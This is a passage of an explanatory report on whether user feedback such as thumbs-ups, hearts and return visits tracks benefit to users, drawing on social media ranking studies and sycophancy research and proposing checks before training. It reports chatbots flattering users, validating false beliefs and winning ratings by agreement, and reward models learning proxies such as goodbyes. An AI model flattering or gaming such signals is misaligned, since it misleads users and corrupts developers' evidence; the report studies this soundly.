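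The head of product then suggests counting a thumbs-up twice if the user comes back the next day, arguing that regular users know the product best. The team files this as a minor change to an existing signal. The person who assigns tiers sends it to tier 3 because the new formula would reward return visits, even though the signal is still called a thumbs rating. At the panel, the head of product shows that returning users write more detailed comments. Two members reply that the team could give more weight to detailed comments without rewarding return visits, and the panel rejects the proposal.

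The chief executive, who wants more daily users by the end of the quarter, can still take the case to the directors. In the written request, the chief executive would have to explain how rewarding return visits would make the model better for the people who return, and the growth target isn't a reason to think it would. If the chief executive has no better argument, the team can go back to tier 2 with a proposal based on the comments.

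## What social media ranking shows about engagement signals

Social media companies had to decide whether to reward return visits long before AI developers did. For more than a decade, they have chosen what people see by predicting clicks, comments and shares. Leaked documents and independent experiments provide a fuller record of the results than exists for chatbots.

Recommender systems began with explicit signals, such as Netflix's star ratings. According to the Partnership on AI, designers turned to clicks and purchases because it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched. AI developers face a similar choice between asking users for ratings and inferring preferences from their behavior.

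### How platforms rank a feed

When someone opens a feed, the platform predicts how likely that person is to react to each available post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

Score = w1·P(like) + w2·P(emoji reaction) + w3·P(comment) + …

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe a sum like this as the typical core of a ranking system, to which platforms often add hundreds of other terms. Their paper came out of a workshop with specialists from seven large platforms. The sum has the same form as R, the total reward in chatbot training.

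Suppose the top place in a feed can go to a friend's wedding photo or to an article attacking a politician. The platform makes these (invented) predictions about the user:

| | Like | Emoji reaction | Long comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 20% | 2%, all "love" | 0.5% |
| Political article | 8% | 6%, all "angry" | 0.5% |

In the next table, a like counts as 1, a long comment counts as 30, and emoji reactions have the weights that Facebook used at different times.

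| Weight of a reaction | Wedding photo | Political article | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (from 2017) | 0.45 | 0.53 | Article |
| 4 (2018) | 0.43 | 0.47 | Article |
| 1.5 (2020) | 0.38 | 0.32 | Photo |
| Love 2, angry 0 (from September 2020) | 0.39 | 0.23 | Photo |

These two posts switch order at a weight of 3, so cutting the weight from 5 to 4 doesn't change their order. A company that lowers a weight a little and sees no change can't conclude that the weight is harmless.

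Platforms also push bad posts down by multiplying their scores by a fraction, which works only if scores stay within a normal range. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that the company's scores had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. A fixed safety penalty in post-training can fail in the same way if the reward for user approval has no upper limit.

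Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a company can pursue engagement: the weights in its ranking formula, company-wide goals such as daily users, team goals that run for six to twelve months, and launch tests that usually last one or two weeks. A company could give quality a large weight in the formula and still cancel every change that lowered use in a two-week test. This distinction helps reconcile two views of the industry. Platform specialists writing in Lawfare object that companies don't optimise for engagement alone, because they also need a healthy platform in the long run. Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement.

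### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports, from internal documents, that Facebook's ranking formula counted each reaction as five likes from 2017. The company reasoned that someone who took the extra step of picking an emoji had probably been more affected by the post. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that this was possible.

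In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He said these interactions would be better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected users to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the company's memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook measured the change's success by giving each interaction points: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. It then adjusted the points with multipliers based on how closely the two people were connected.

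Facebook checked its weights against what people value by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report on KEYT's website. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, so Facebook adjusted the weights for relationships. But Facebook could not learn from the survey what publishers would start posting once a comment counted as much as 30 likes.

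By August 2018, tests showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. In repeated surveys that summer, many people felt that their feeds had got worse. But when Facebook compared users with a holdout group, a random group that kept the old ranking, it found that the change had raised the number reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A separate comparison of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. The holdout comparisons are better evidence than the surveys of how the ranking affected individual users, because other events in 2018 could have lowered people's opinion of Facebook. However, they don't show whether publishers changed what they wrote, because both groups see posts from the same publishers.

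Publishers and political parties said they had changed what they wrote because of Facebook's new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to attack opponents less harshly but used what worked. These sources had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negative posts. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when they found in their own data that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts.

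Angry reactions were few compared with likes across the whole site, but they mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced only about 3 per cent as many points as likes. A reward for user approval could similarly have almost no effect on the average answer but a large effect on answers about particular topics, such as a quarrel with a partner.

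### Who refused the fixes

In July 2019, Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, proposed counting some reactions as a single like or as nothing. "Angry", "wow" and "haha" all appeared more often on toxic posts. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer. Facebook dropped the worldwide change at the last minute. Merrill and Oremus don't identify who decided this, but a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions. Employees had argued that anger is a core human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. That is a fair reason not to suppress angry posts but a poor one for giving them five times the credit of a like, since weighting all emotions equally was also a choice about what to promote.

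The other main proposal was to limit a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. In April Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. He was open to testing it, but she wrote in her memo that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

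Staff believed MSI was causing the harm, and Zuckerberg used the same metric to decide whether they could fix it. An effective fix was likely to fail that test, because a formula that gives less credit for comments and reshares will usually produce fewer of them. An approver reviewing a signal already in use should therefore judge its removal by something other than the metric the signal was meant to raise.

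Facebook eventually made most of these changes. In 2020 it cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, after research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. That September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. It also stopped counting one-character comments. These had been worth 15 likes each, and people had been posting them to push content up the feed. In 2021 it reduced the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

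According to Facebook's data scientists, after the company cut the weight of anger reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook adjusted several signals at about the same time, so the zero weight may not explain all of the improvement. The company had counted each anger reaction as four or five likes for about three years to protect engagement, but removing that weight apparently did not reduce engagement.

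### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

YouTube changed its main signal earlier and more willingly. In 2011 it optimised for clicks and views, which rewarded misleading titles. By YouTube's account, someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on video after video of fans talking in their bedrooms, and every click counted as a success. In 2012 the company added watch time to its recommendations. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but YouTube kept the change, and Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long term.

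Watch time had its own weakness, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against real answers it kept out of the model's training data.

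YouTube kept engagement as a goal. Fortune reported in 2019 that its two new internal metrics were "quality watch time" and total time on the site. In an interview summarised by Social Media Today, a YouTube employee said the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". Satisfaction is thus partly a means to retention, and YouTube hasn't published what it does when the two conflict.

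YouTube also found that satisfaction was not enough for news and science, because someone may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For such topics, the company pays people to judge accuracy and expertise under published guidelines, trains a model on their judgments, and gives the model's output priority over viewers' ratings. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, US watch time of those videos from recommendations fell by 70 per cent. YouTube is reporting its own success, so its figures may not be reliable. The design is still sensible, because it relies on trained raters to judge accuracy and uses viewers' ratings only to measure enjoyment.

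### What users say they want

If engagement showed what people want, a feed ranked by engagement would contain more of the posts they ask for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed of each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

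The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. A positive number means ratings were higher in the engagement-ranked feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
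| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

So the ranking gave people slightly more of what they wanted overall, but it chose political tweets they wanted less than those a chronological feed would have shown. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Theories of inconsistent preferences describe this gap, in which people act on impulses they would reject on reflection.

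Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a real platform might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets made the feed much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

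A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is closer to this stated preference than to a click. Replacing engagement with explicit ratings may therefore remove content that people regret but still give them answers that match their views. Correcting for that requires a second criterion, as in the tie-breaking experiment.

AI developers could copy the item surveys that platforms use to collect stated preferences. An item survey asks a random sample of users about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. Random sampling avoids the bias of feedback buttons, which a small and unrepresentative group presses most. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used such surveys for ranking. In a 15-day test on Facebook, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. But predictions of survey answers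 are crude. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, so the predictions explained about 4 per cent of the variation. Wording also matters, since people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

### Quality and long-term retention

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. In the same experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The usual ranking included measures of quality as well as engagement, and the chronological feed dropped both.

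Those quality measures can raise retention further. They score a post independently of the person viewing it, for example as clickbait, spam or a reliable source. The best evidence comes from experiments that lasted long enough for the effect to reverse:

| Experiment | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group | After one month, about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, lower overall activity |
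| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After about three months, more watch time than in a comparison group |

The results of a one- or two-week launch test would probably have supported the wrong decisions, which were to remove Facebook's quality measures and to keep YouTube's tabloid videos. OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, could have been misleading in the same way even if its figures on returning users were accurate, because it measured what people did before they had time to tire of the flattery.

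There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Platforms choose which experiments to publish, although the Facebook figures come from leaked material. Several workshop participants said that predicted survey answers had also helped retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. People may also have different reasons for leaving a feed full of clickbait and a flattering chatbot, because clickbait disappoints whoever clicks on it, while flattery can keep pleasing people until something exposes it.

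### Small effects on attitudes

Even large changes in ranking rarely have much effect on what people believe or how they feel about their lives. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such changes usually shift well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. During the 2020 US election, researchers ran experiments on Meta's platforms that made feeds chronological, hid reshares or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization.

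*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a browser extension that reordered X feeds without the company's help. A language model identified political posts expressing attitudes such as support for partisan violence or distrust of opponents. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

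The evidence is less clear on whether cleaner feeds reduce engagement. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. According to The Decoder's summary of the version published in *Science* in November 2025, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Any loss of engagement appears to have been small.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger and longer test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another added reliable news. Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards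 the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly in the groups that received added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the researchers had not tested the rankings on users first, or because news about opponents is depressing. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy or support for partisan violence. With ten main outcomes, one result that just passes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold could be due to chance, though the similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes that less likely.

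In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one, views did not move back. Neither switch affected polarization. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

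These effects are far smaller than the changes in content that Milli and colleagues measured, so detecting them takes far more people. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 17,000 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, but only about 270 for an effect of 0.24. Stray and colleagues needed fewer people partly because they compared each participant's answers before and after. An AI developer that waits for a measurable change in users' well-being may therefore miss a problem that it could have found by examining a few hundred answers.

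### From feeds to chatbots

A feed selects from existing posts, whereas training changes what a model writes for everyone. The worst effects that Facebook staff described came in two steps. The ranking formula promoted divisive posts, and then publishers and political parties learned to write more of them. The second step took months, and the publishers and parties could choose not to take it. In reinforcement learning, both steps happen within one training run, because the model that receives the reward also writes the answers.

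The small effects in the re-ranking experiments are therefore weak reassurance about chatbots. Stray and colleagues note that their design could not measure how creators would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. They also could not alter feeds in mobile apps, where most people use social media. A developer who compares two trained models doesn't have the problem of unmeasured creator responses, because the model has already adapted to the reward and its answers show the result before release.

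Training also spreads one group's preferences to everyone else. A feed scores posts separately for each person, so someone who never reacts to angry posts should see fewer of them. But a model trained on thumbs ratings gives more agreeable answers even to people who have never rated one. Findings about feeds apply most directly to memory and reply selection like Chai's, which are the closest equivalents to a feed.

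Facebook could set the weight for anger to zero and rank the next feed without it. OpenAI could not do this with HH and had to restore an older model. But a quick reversal may not undo the effects on users, as the people who kept following activists on X show. If a chatbot has stored memories of what pleased someone under the old model, a new model that reads them could continue the old model's behavior.

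The findings about anger are the least likely to apply to chatbots. People on social media argue in front of an audience, and reshares spread the argument to strangers. Most chatbot conversations are private, so flattery is more likely than outrage to increase engagement, although provocation may also get replies, as it seemed to with BlenderBot.

The evidence on retention applies only partly to chatbots. If a team wants to train on return visits, an approver has good reason to ask whether more accurate answers would also bring people back, and to be sceptical of a two-week test. But YouTube and Facebook could rely on users eventually tiring of junk, and nobody has published a two-year holdout showing whether people also tire of a flattering chatbot.

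## Checking whether a signal tracks benefit to users

People may never tire of flattery, so an approver can't rely on falling retention to expose a bad signal. Before any training, the team proposing a signal should have to show that answers that score higher on it also leave users better off. This check should start with who gives the feedback.

### Who reacts, and when

Hearts on Meta AI's messages were rare and clustered in personal chats and at farewells. In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A reward model trained on these hearts can't distinguish approval of the goodbye from approval of the conversation before it, so it learns to score goodbyes highly.

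This is selection bias. The reactions come from an unrepresentative set of people and moments, but the model trained on them serves everyone. Meta's team oversampled hearts until they made up 10 per cent of a million training examples. This gave the reward model more hearts to learn from, but no information about users who never leave them.

Suppose, for illustration, that companionship chats make up 10 per cent of messages and get hearts on 0.55 per cent of them, while all other messages get hearts on 0.05 per cent. The overall rate is 0.1 per cent, as at Meta, and more than half of all hearts come from companionship chats. A new version of the model gushes more, and hearts rise by 30 per cent in companionship chats but fall by 20 per cent everywhere else. Total hearts rise by 7.5 per cent, even though the model did worse in the chats that make up 90 per cent of messages. If the team instead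 weights the two changes by each type of chat's share of messages, it gets a fall of 15 per cent.

Weighting by topic can't correct for selection within a topic. If the people who leave hearts in relationship chats are mostly those who wanted to hear that they were right, weighting their hearts differently won't show what the others thought. To find that out, the team needs an item survey, like those on social media, that includes users who left no reaction. The team should also report how many people didn't reply.

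The mix of people who give feedback can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that signs of vulnerability in users became more common. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. But a better model also makes fewer basic mistakes for users to report, so personal conversations would make up more of the rated sample even if nothing else had changed. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. A change in a model's thumbs-up rate from one year to the next is hard to interpret for the same reason.

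### Why a correlation with retention is not enough

Meta's team chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention. The analysis adjusted for how many messages people sent on their first day and how often they generated images, but not for temperament. People who enjoy chatting to a machine may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. If so, a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily increase retention.

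Across ten versions of the model, Han and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score for each version and the hearts that version received from live users. Even with so few versions, the true correlation is probably above 0.8. This is evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but an approver needs to know whether hearts track benefit to users.

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival, because it gives an answer sooner. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate, which researchers usually apply as four conditions:

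- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the outcome.
- The surrogate is correlated with the outcome.
- For patients with the same surrogate value, it makes no difference to the expected outcome whether they had the treatment.

For a feedback signal, the treatment is the change to the model, the surrogate is the signal, and the outcome is benefit to the user. A correlation between the signal and retention is evidence only for the third condition, and only if retention is itself the benefit. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. For example, a change that makes the model more flattering violates this condition when it raises ratings without helping users.

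Ignoring the fourth condition has led to deaths. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate measure that correlates with better outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse.

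The same thing can happen with thumbs ratings. In this invented example, two models each give advice in 1,000 conversations:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a thumbs-up | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, advice helped | 280 (70%) | 300 (50%) |
| Conversations without a thumbs-up | 600 | 400 |
| Of these, advice helped | 240 (40%) | 120 (30%) |
| **All conversations in which advice helped** | **520** | **420** |

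With either model, advice that earned a thumbs-up helped more often than advice that didn't. Going by the old model's figures, a team would expect 1,000 conversations with 600 thumbs-ups to include 580 helpful ones (600 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.4). The actual number is 420, because the new model gets many of its extra thumbs-ups by agreeing with people who are about to make a mistake. The team couldn't have learned this from any amount of the old model's data, since the old model didn't flatter people in that way. An approver should therefore ask for experiments in which someone deliberately varied the answers.

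Few surrogates in medicine fully meet Prentice's fourth condition. Researchers therefore also compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. A developer that has kept its old candidate models could similarly check whether the models that improve a signal most also benefit users most.

### Impulses and considered preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company that sincerely wants to benefit its users can go wrong by assuming that retention is a safe goal because people return voluntarily. Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side, and counts only the considered side's gains as benefit. They had feeds and videos in mind, but the model could apply equally to a chatbot's answers.

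Each answer is worth v on average for as long as the user still has a use for more, and W is the value of doing something else instead. After each answer, there is a probability q that the user still has a use for another. There is also a probability p that the answer tempts the user to carry on without thinking, whether or not another answer would be of any use. The expected results are:

Answers per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

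Net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered side stays away and both results are zero. The table sets W to 1 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Version of the chatbot | v | q | p | Answers per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
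| More tempting, with better answers | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Too tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If visits grow from 5 answers to 9 or 10, a team can't tell from the length whether the benefit to users has doubled or nearly vanished. Longer visits don't prove that the benefit has fallen either, because a chatbot can become more tempting and more useful at once, as the fourth row shows.

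People still come back when the net benefit of a visit falls from 5 to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only how tempting its content is, the version with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit, and any further temptation makes the user quit abruptly. Return visits could therefore stay high until shortly before people leave.

The model also assumes that people can estimate what a visit is worth to them, which may not hold when they are flattered. Someone who never finds out that the advice was bad will overestimate the value of the next visit, so their return is even weaker evidence of benefit.

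In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observed people wanting more conversation with an AI model while enjoying it less. About 2,000 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted its internal activations so that, for some participants, it sought a relationship through warmth, humour and claims of personal experience, and for others it avoided one.

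In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by about 6 points). Their emotional and social health was no better. The study set how often people took part, so it measured what they wanted rather than how often they chose to return.

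### What people reward

Most early work on sycophancy dealt with explicit claims, which people can check. This includes Sharma and colleagues' 2023 finding that raters favour agreement. Cheng and colleagues studied advice on personal conflicts, where flattery is harder to recognise. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment.

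In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
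|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

People in the live chat also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, but only 50 per cent after a sycophantic one. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether a model is honest won't reliably expose flattery.

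Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, these results are much stronger evidence than a correlation. But the experiments measured intentions after a single conversation and had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who were unwilling to apologise may not have been at fault.

Ratings from everyday use follow a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* used a classifier to find Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. When beliefs were at risk, it was most often because the model had validated what the user already thought. These conversations earned thumbs-ups more often than the average rated conversation.

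The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Thumbs-ups were well below average in conversations where users had sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it, but stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief. Apparently, people rate harmful conversations lower only when they notice the harm. The study compares different conversations, though, so it can't show how the same person would have rated a franker answer.

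*Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful ones. This selection made harmful answers neither much more nor much less common, so the model favoured them less than raw thumbs ratings would suggest. Training on more carefully designed data may therefore avoid amplifying the problem without correcting it.

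### Heavy use and loneliness

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. In one, according to New Atlas, OpenAI analysed more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 users who had volunteered to report how they felt about the service. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

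People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use.

This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them. The researchers randomly assigned text or voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. That adjustment doesn't account for events during the month, such as a break-up that makes someone both lonelier and more talkative. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences.

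The randomised part of the trial also gives evidence that not everything that increases use is harmful. People assigned a version of ChatGPT with an emotionally expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. But among people who spent the same amount of time, the voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent. This advantage faded with longer daily use. The comparison is also imperfect, because the voice affected how long people talked.

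An approver can therefore reject time spent as proof of benefit without treating it as proof of harm. If every message counts equally in training, the people who talk most also have the most influence on the model. In this trial, those people were doing worst. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes a day, about five times the mean. Giving each user the same total weight would reduce heavy users' influence.

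### The case for trusting users

Users know things about their own situation that annotators can't. A programmer finds out whether the code runs, and someone who asked for help with a letter to their landlord knows how the landlord is likely to take it. Unlike annotators, users also live with the consequences of an answer. Users' tastes don't always conflict with expert judgment. Han and colleagues found that the reward for hearts was positively correlated with the reward for helpfulness, which annotators had judged.

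Experts can also be wrong about what counts as flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none involved asking people how they perceived the answers. Users may see some answers that a test labels sycophantic as ordinary tact. For example, someone who is grieving may want comfort rather than an assessment.

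Return visits can also be good evidence of usefulness. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer visits mean happier users if nothing tempts people to stay against their own judgment. That assumption is reasonable for someone who opens a coding assistant every morning, checks its work and could switch to a competitor in minutes, but poor for someone who asks every night whether their partner is to blame.

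User feedback is therefore more trustworthy when users can check the answer. The Claude study found the potential for distortion in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, but far less often in software development. Hearts come mostly from personal conversations, where answers are hardest to check, so they need more scrutiny than a signal that comes mostly from coding.

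Asking users whether an answer helped may give a sounder signal than asking whether they liked it. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging but no more helpful, and that judgment stayed stable throughout the month. But careful wording is not enough, because Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies as better in quality.

### Four checks before training

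There seems to be no published standard for how well a signal must track benefit to users, so the checks and thresholds below are proposals. A team could run all four checks on existing answers, without training a model.

Delayed ratings test whether a preference lasts. The team randomly gives users one of two styles of answer and asks for a rating immediately and again after four weeks of use. A reasonable minimum is for the preferred style to keep half its initial lead. The relationship-seeking versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have failed, since their lead in engagement shrank by 62 per cent.

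Waiting doesn't help if the user never learns the truth, so the team should also collect ratings after the user knows the facts. For a factual answer, the team shows the user a verified correction and asks for a new rating. For advice, it asks what happened when the user followed it. The team then measures the share of thumbs-ups that users withdraw. An approver might accept 10 per cent withdrawn for restaurant tips but only 2 per cent for medical questions.

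Expert review can catch mistakes that users haven't noticed. Specialists grade a mix of answers that users liked and other answers, without seeing the ratings. To limit the influence of their own taste, they should mark only faults they can name, such as a false statement or a missing risk. Suppose 70 per cent of 400 liked answers are free of faults, compared with 60 per cent of 400 others. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points, so the signal passes. If only 65 per cent of the liked answers were free of faults, the interval would include zero and the signal would fail.

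The final check tests directly whether the signal rewards flattery. The team writes a frank answer and a flattering answer to the same question, with the same facts, and shows each to comparable users. It then counts how often the flattering answer earns more of the signal. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so if the approver will tolerate a true rate of at most 55 per cent, the flattering answer must earn more of the signal in no more than half of the pairs.

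| Check | The signal fails if |
|---|---|
| Delayed ratings | The preferred style loses more than half its lead in four weeks |
| Ratings after the facts are known | Users withdraw more thumbs-ups than the limit for that topic |
| Expert review | Liked answers are not clearly freer of faults than others |
| Frank and flattering pairs | The flattering answer wins more than half of 400 pairs |

The approver should set the thresholds before anyone sees the results, and someone outside the proposing team should draw the samples. Each topic needs its own result, because a signal's good results on code could otherwise hide that it rewards flattery in relationship advice. A signal that fails on one topic can still go forward for the others if the team can reliably keep that topic's feedback out of training.

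## Testing what training on the signal does

The four checks in the previous section use existing answers, so they can't detect behaviour that a model learns only once training rewards it. An approver should also ask for trial runs, in which the team trains several versions of the model, some with the signal and some without, and compares how they behave. At least one version should combine the signal with the other changes planned for the release, because OpenAI tested its changes one at a time in April 2025 and missed their combined effect.

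### Meta's heart reactions at three weights

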